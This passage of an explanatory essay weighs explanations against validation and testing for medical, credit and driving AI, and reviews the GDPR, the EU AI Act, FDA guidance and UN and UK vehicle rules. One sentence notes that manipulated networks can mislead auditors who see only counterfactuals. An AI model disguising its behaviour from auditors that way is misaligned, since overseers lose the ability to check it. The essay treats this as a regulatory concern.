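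Validation could reveal the bias in Jabbour and colleagues' model without relying on a busy clinician to notice that a heatmap highlighted bones. Suppose a hospital tested the model on 1,000 patients aged 80 or over, of whom 300 had pneumonia. The model would give all 1,000 a high likelihood of pneumonia, including the 700 without it. Anyone who broke the results down by age would see this at once.

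Somebody has to think of breaking the results down by age, though, and explanations can suggest what to check. In an example from *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024), researchers trained a model on hundreds of variables from intensive-care records to predict which patients would die, and a visit from a priest turned out to be a strong predictor. The model would be accurate in that hospital and might pass an ordinary validation test, then fail wherever priests visited at different times. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (2025) recommends collecting explanations over many cases and comparing the features behind correct predictions with those behind incorrect ones. This is compatible with Ghassemi and colleagues' argument, which concerns decisions about single patients, and it leaves the comparison to people with the time and data to make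 it.

If validation shows that a model is right for 90% of patients, a doctor still needs to know whether a particular patient is one of the other 10%. Validating the model alone also doesn't measure how well doctors perform when they use it. GPT-4 outperformed the radiologists who used it, and the emergency physicians gained nothing from an accurate model, so a hospital needs to test its staff using the model as well as the model by itself.

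Explanations may help clinicians most when they are not presented as support for the model's answer. The two safety studies with good results in the 2026 review both took this approach. One tested a "judicial" display, which set out the evidence for and against a diagnosis, as opposing lawyers would. Ten clinicians made more accurate diagnoses with it than with a single prediction, and their trust better matched whether the model was right. The other tested a "frictional" display, meant to make people stop and think, which showed 16 clinicians similar past cases instead of a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%.

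Both designs make the clinician compare possibilities before agreeing, but the samples are tiny and the second gain is small. Spitzer and colleagues' list of five diagnoses is a reason for caution, because it also offered alternatives and radiologists adopted more of the model's mistakes. The list included a short argument for each diagnosis, while the judicial display also includes arguments against. If that is the important difference, showing arguments against the model's first choice should reduce over-reliance even without listing alternatives. Repeating Jabbour and colleagues' experiment with the same biased models, but with the judicial display instead of heatmaps, would be a good way to test this.

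## Legal duties to explain automated decisions

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose what to explain and to whom, but lawmakers have made some of these choices too. EU law gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions, and both EU and US rules cover what clinicians should be able to understand about their software. For automated cars, the rules rely mostly on safety evidence, recorded data and reporting.

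| Rule | Who receives information | When | What they can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | A person subject to a fully automated decision | On request, normally within a month | Contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A person affected by a decision that relied on certain high-risk systems | On request, after the decision | Use the explanation in a complaint or a court case |
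| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Hospitals and the staff who oversee the system | Before and during use | Disregard, override or stop the system |
| US guidance on decision support | Clinicians | With the software and its recommendations | Make their own decision |
| UN rules on automated driving | Approval authorities and investigators | Before approval and after incidents | Refuse or withdraw approval |
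| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The government and its inspectors | Before authorisation and after incidents | Suspend or withdraw authorisation, or recommend changes |

### A refused phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 usually also lets them give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

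In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case from Vienna, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) decided how much information this means. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because a credit agency's automated assessment had rated her a bad risk. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

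The judges held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The agency can't meet this duty just by sending a complicated formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise or easy to understand. A company must explain its system even if the system is complex. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used.

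A court-appointed expert in Vienna had recommended giving CK much more, including the formula, the value she received for each factor, and scores calculated by the same rule over 12 months, so that she could check whether the explanation was true. The CJEU did not adopt this recommendation.

### Whether a counterfactual would be enough

The judgment comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations. The CJEU said the Vienna court could find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Wachter and colleagues had proposed much the same in 2017, with the GDPR in mind. But the judges left the decision to the Vienna court and were discussing profiling like CK's, so they did not approve counterfactuals for every system.

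A company could also choose a counterfactual that suits it. Suppose a credit agency refuses a 24-year-old, but its model would have accepted her if she were 30 or lived in a richer district. The counterfactual about her address gives her better grounds for a complaint, so the agency has good reason to send her the one about her age. A search designed to give advice would probably leave out her age because she can't change it, although she might need it to contest the decision. The judges referred to the personal data "taken into account", without limiting this to data a person can change, so a single convenient counterfactual might not be enough.

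The words "actually applied" in effect require an explanation to be faithful as well as intelligible. Counterfactuals for the favourable score that the Vienna agency sent to CK would have been easy to understand and correct about that score, but they would not have explained why the phone company refused her. The CJEU required the agency to explain how it had reached the result that was really used, if the Vienna court confirmed that this result differed from the one sent to CK.

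The judges did not say how to test an explanation for faithfulness, or that CK must be able to test it herself. If a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had ruled out access to trade secrets as a general rule, and the CJEU held that EU law doesn't allow this. A regulator in that position should ask for the model itself, because an auditor who sees only counterfactuals can be misled, as Slack and colleagues showed with manipulated networks.

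An attention map would probably not satisfy the duty. It could show CK that the model gave her address a high weight, but not whether the address counted for or against her, or whether a different one would have changed the decision. It would also need to pass an intervention test before anyone could call it an account of what the system did.

Patients will often fall outside this right because a doctor usually makes the final decision, but the boundary is not completely clear. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes an earlier CJEU ruling, *SCHUFA*, under which a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. A patient might make the same argument about a risk score that a hospital's doctors nearly always follow. Under Article 22, fully automated decisions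 that use health data also generally require the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies when people in an organisation rely on the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The affected person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

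The explanation therefore concerns the decision as well as the model. For instance, a hospital might have to explain that a nurse saw a patient's risk score but gave more weight to the patient's breathing. A counterfactual could help explain the score, but only the nurse could explain why the breathing mattered more. The article doesn't mention faithfulness, though a false explanation could hardly be called meaningful.

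Article 86 covers only systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. Most diagnostic software is high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is on that list, so the article doesn't apply to it. A patient whom software placed at the back of an emergency queue could ask for an explanation, but the article gives no such right to a patient whose doctor relied on software that misread an X-ray.

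It is also unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July 2026. Most of the Act's high-risk rules were due to apply six days later. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the law postpones sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter III. Article 86 is in chapter IX, so its date may not have moved. But the rules that make a system high-risk are in section 1, and they don't apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. Until then, a bank or hospital could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain.

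### What clinicians must be able to understand

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can interpret their output and oversee them. Article 13 is mainly about the instructions that come with a system, which must cover its purpose, its accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. They must also describe any features that help explain its output.

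Article 14 covers the people who oversee the system. It requires developers to make it possible for them to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it isn't working properly;
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly, using whatever tools are available;
- disregard or reverse its output, or stop the system.

These are close to the three abilities that make up informed oversight, but they do not explicitly include predicting the system's output. The two articles will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028.

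A heatmap could count as one of the tools for interpreting an output, but Article 14 doesn't require one. If a hospital relied on heatmaps to prevent over-reliance, the Michigan trial would be evidence against that approach, because heatmaps there did little to counter a biased model. A warning that the model overdiagnoses pneumonia in patients over 80 would address the problem more directly, and Article 13 already provides a place for it. Even so, a clear warning could make clinicians aware of over-reliance without reducing the number of wrong outputs they accept.

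In the United States, explaining a recommendation can exempt software from regulation. In 2016 Congress decided that some decision support software is not a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets this exemption. The current version of this non-binding guidance is dated 29 January 2026. To qualify, software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. Hospitals may still be able to use software that fails this test, but the FDA can regulate it as a device.

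The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what the software is for, what data it needs, how they built it and how well it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should flag any relevant data that is missing or looks wrong. This would have helped with the diabetes records that listed living women's blood pressure as zero. The agency adds that clinicians can review a recommendation more easily if they can see how the software applied its logic to their patient.

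A counterfactual could show a clinician part of that logic. "The risk would be below 50% if glucose were 28 points lower" is easy to compare with what the clinician knows about the patient. The clinician would still need the information about clinical studies and a warning that the counterfactual isn't treatment advice.

Attention maps over medical images can't help software qualify as a non-device, because the law always treats software that analyses medical images as a device. The FDA counts photographs of skin as medical images. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify either, since clinicians probably wouldn't have time to review the basis of a recommendation. In one FDA example, a heart-risk model may qualify if it predicts future risk in general, but not if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. The model in Brown and colleagues' survey predicts death or intensive care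 within 24 hours, so it would probably be a device however good its explanations were. Software that gives recommendations directly to patients is also a device.

The exemption therefore covers slower decisions about ordinary medical records, where explanations are most likely to be useful. But the legal test concerns what the developer intends the software to do. The FDA says developers may need to run usability tests in some cases, but it doesn't recommend an intervention test or limit how many wrong recommendations clinicians may accept. Clinicians would find explanations like the ones He and colleagues adjusted for their insulin network easy to review, even where those explanations hid a mistake.

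### Safety cases and recorded data for cars

The AI Act leaves road vehicles almost entirely to separate vehicle laws, so Articles 13, 14 and 86 don't cover driving models. In June 2026 a UN forum approved global regulations for fully autonomous driving, which *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes as the first.

The forum approved two sets of rules because countries belong to different treaties. The Global Technical Regulation is for members of a 1998 agreement, including the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member then starts its own process for adopting the rules, and must explain in writing if it finds that it can't adopt them. The UN Regulation belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. According to a notice from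 the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July, it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the members object within six months. It is not yet in force, and can't be before the end of January 2027.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces UN meeting reports on both sets of rules. The rules rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on how the manufacturer manages safety, how its cars perform once they are on the road, and a document called a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to sell.

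For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car gives way to people who cross outside a crosswalk. It could argue that the software tracks everyone near the road and predicts where they will go, and cite thousands of simulated crossings and a series of track tests as evidence. Uber could not have truthfully made this argument about its software in early 2018.

Counterfactual street scenes could be useful evidence in a safety case. A manufacturer could change hundreds of green lights to red in images and report how often the planned path changed to a stop. An approval authority would still need to ask which scenes the image generator couldn't produce. An attention map that highlights the red lights would be much weaker evidence, because the claim is about what the car does and the map shows only part of a calculation. A safety case therefore requires faithfulness indirectly, since the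 evidence has to support the claim, but it doesn't require an explanation that a passenger could understand.

The rules also apply after approval. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, manufacturers must report critical and significant occurrences, and the cars must be able to record safety-relevant data. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a correction proposed in April 2026 that would require camera images from seven seconds before to seven seconds after a triggering event.

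That window would have covered the whole approach in Tempe, where the software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. In San Francisco, a recording triggered by the impact would have shown the taxi driving on with the pedestrian underneath, but would have ended 1.8 seconds before the taxi came to rest. The images would help investigators establish what happened, but they would also need the exact network and its other inputs to rerun the scene.

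Investigators also need to read the data without depending on the manufacturer. One proposal for the UN's guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would have them retrieve it through an interface that follows a public standard. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, which describes British work on the UN's data requirements, says that recorded data will also help regulators check the claims in a manufacturer's safety case.

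The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard in national law. The government must write safety principles that aim for authorised cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Official inspectors can investigate incidents to reduce future risks, but not to assign blame. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give the authorities false safety information or withhold safety information they need, with a more serious offence if someone is killed or badly hurt as a result. These offences address what went wrong in Cruise's meetings with regulators. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

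### The right to an explanation against testing and monitoring

The case for a right to an explanation is that a system can perform well in tests across many people and still wrong one of them. A credit model that is right 95% of the time can still confuse someone with a neighbour, and she needs to know what information the company used in her case before she can correct it. The CJEU reasoned that the right to contest a decision would not fully protect people who couldn't understand the reasons for it. CK's case also shows that merely asking can expose a problem, since the agency's answer revealed a score that was inconsistent with the refusal.

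The same case shows how little one person can achieve this way. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had broken the law. CK was still trying to enforce that ruling when the CJEU gave its judgment in February 2025, and the case then had to go back to the court in Vienna. Few people would fight for more than five years over a €10 phone contract. Someone who does get an explanation sees only their own case, so they can't tell whether the model treats a whole group unfairly, which a regulator with thousands of decisions could check quickly.

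Explanations can also do harm if they falsely reassure people, which is why Ghassemi and colleagues prefer thorough validation of medical models. An explanation comes too late to help a pedestrian in front of an automated car. Pedestrians are protected when someone tests the car beforehand and takes it off the road if it turns out to be dangerous.

But testing can't settle everything either, particularly when the harm is rare. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, which is roughly the US rate. If an automated car were just as dangerous, the chance of it driving $n$ miles without a death would be

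$$P(0)=e^{-n/100{,}000{,}000}$$

A manufacturer would need about 300 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its car was safer than human drivers, and a major software update could make much of that evidence out of date. This is a good reason to ask for a safety case instead of one number, but approval then depends partly on an argument written by the company that wants to sell the car.

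A test's result also depends on what the tester compares. Draft UN guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs would let manufacturers choose how to work out what a competent and careful human driver would do, as long as they explain their choice. Waymo's estimate for the crash in Santa Monica shows how much this choice can affect the result.

Existing law sets fairly sensible requirements for each kind of system. People can demand explanations of credit decisions, where they have time to read them and a decision to contest, while cars must pass an assessment before they reach the road. The law's weakness is that nobody has to test the explanations themselves. For credit scores, this would be easy to fix. The law could require a company that tells someone "we would have accepted you at a different address" to run the changed application through the model it used and keep the result for the regulator.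 The check would take seconds and would have caught a counterfactual calculated from the wrong score.
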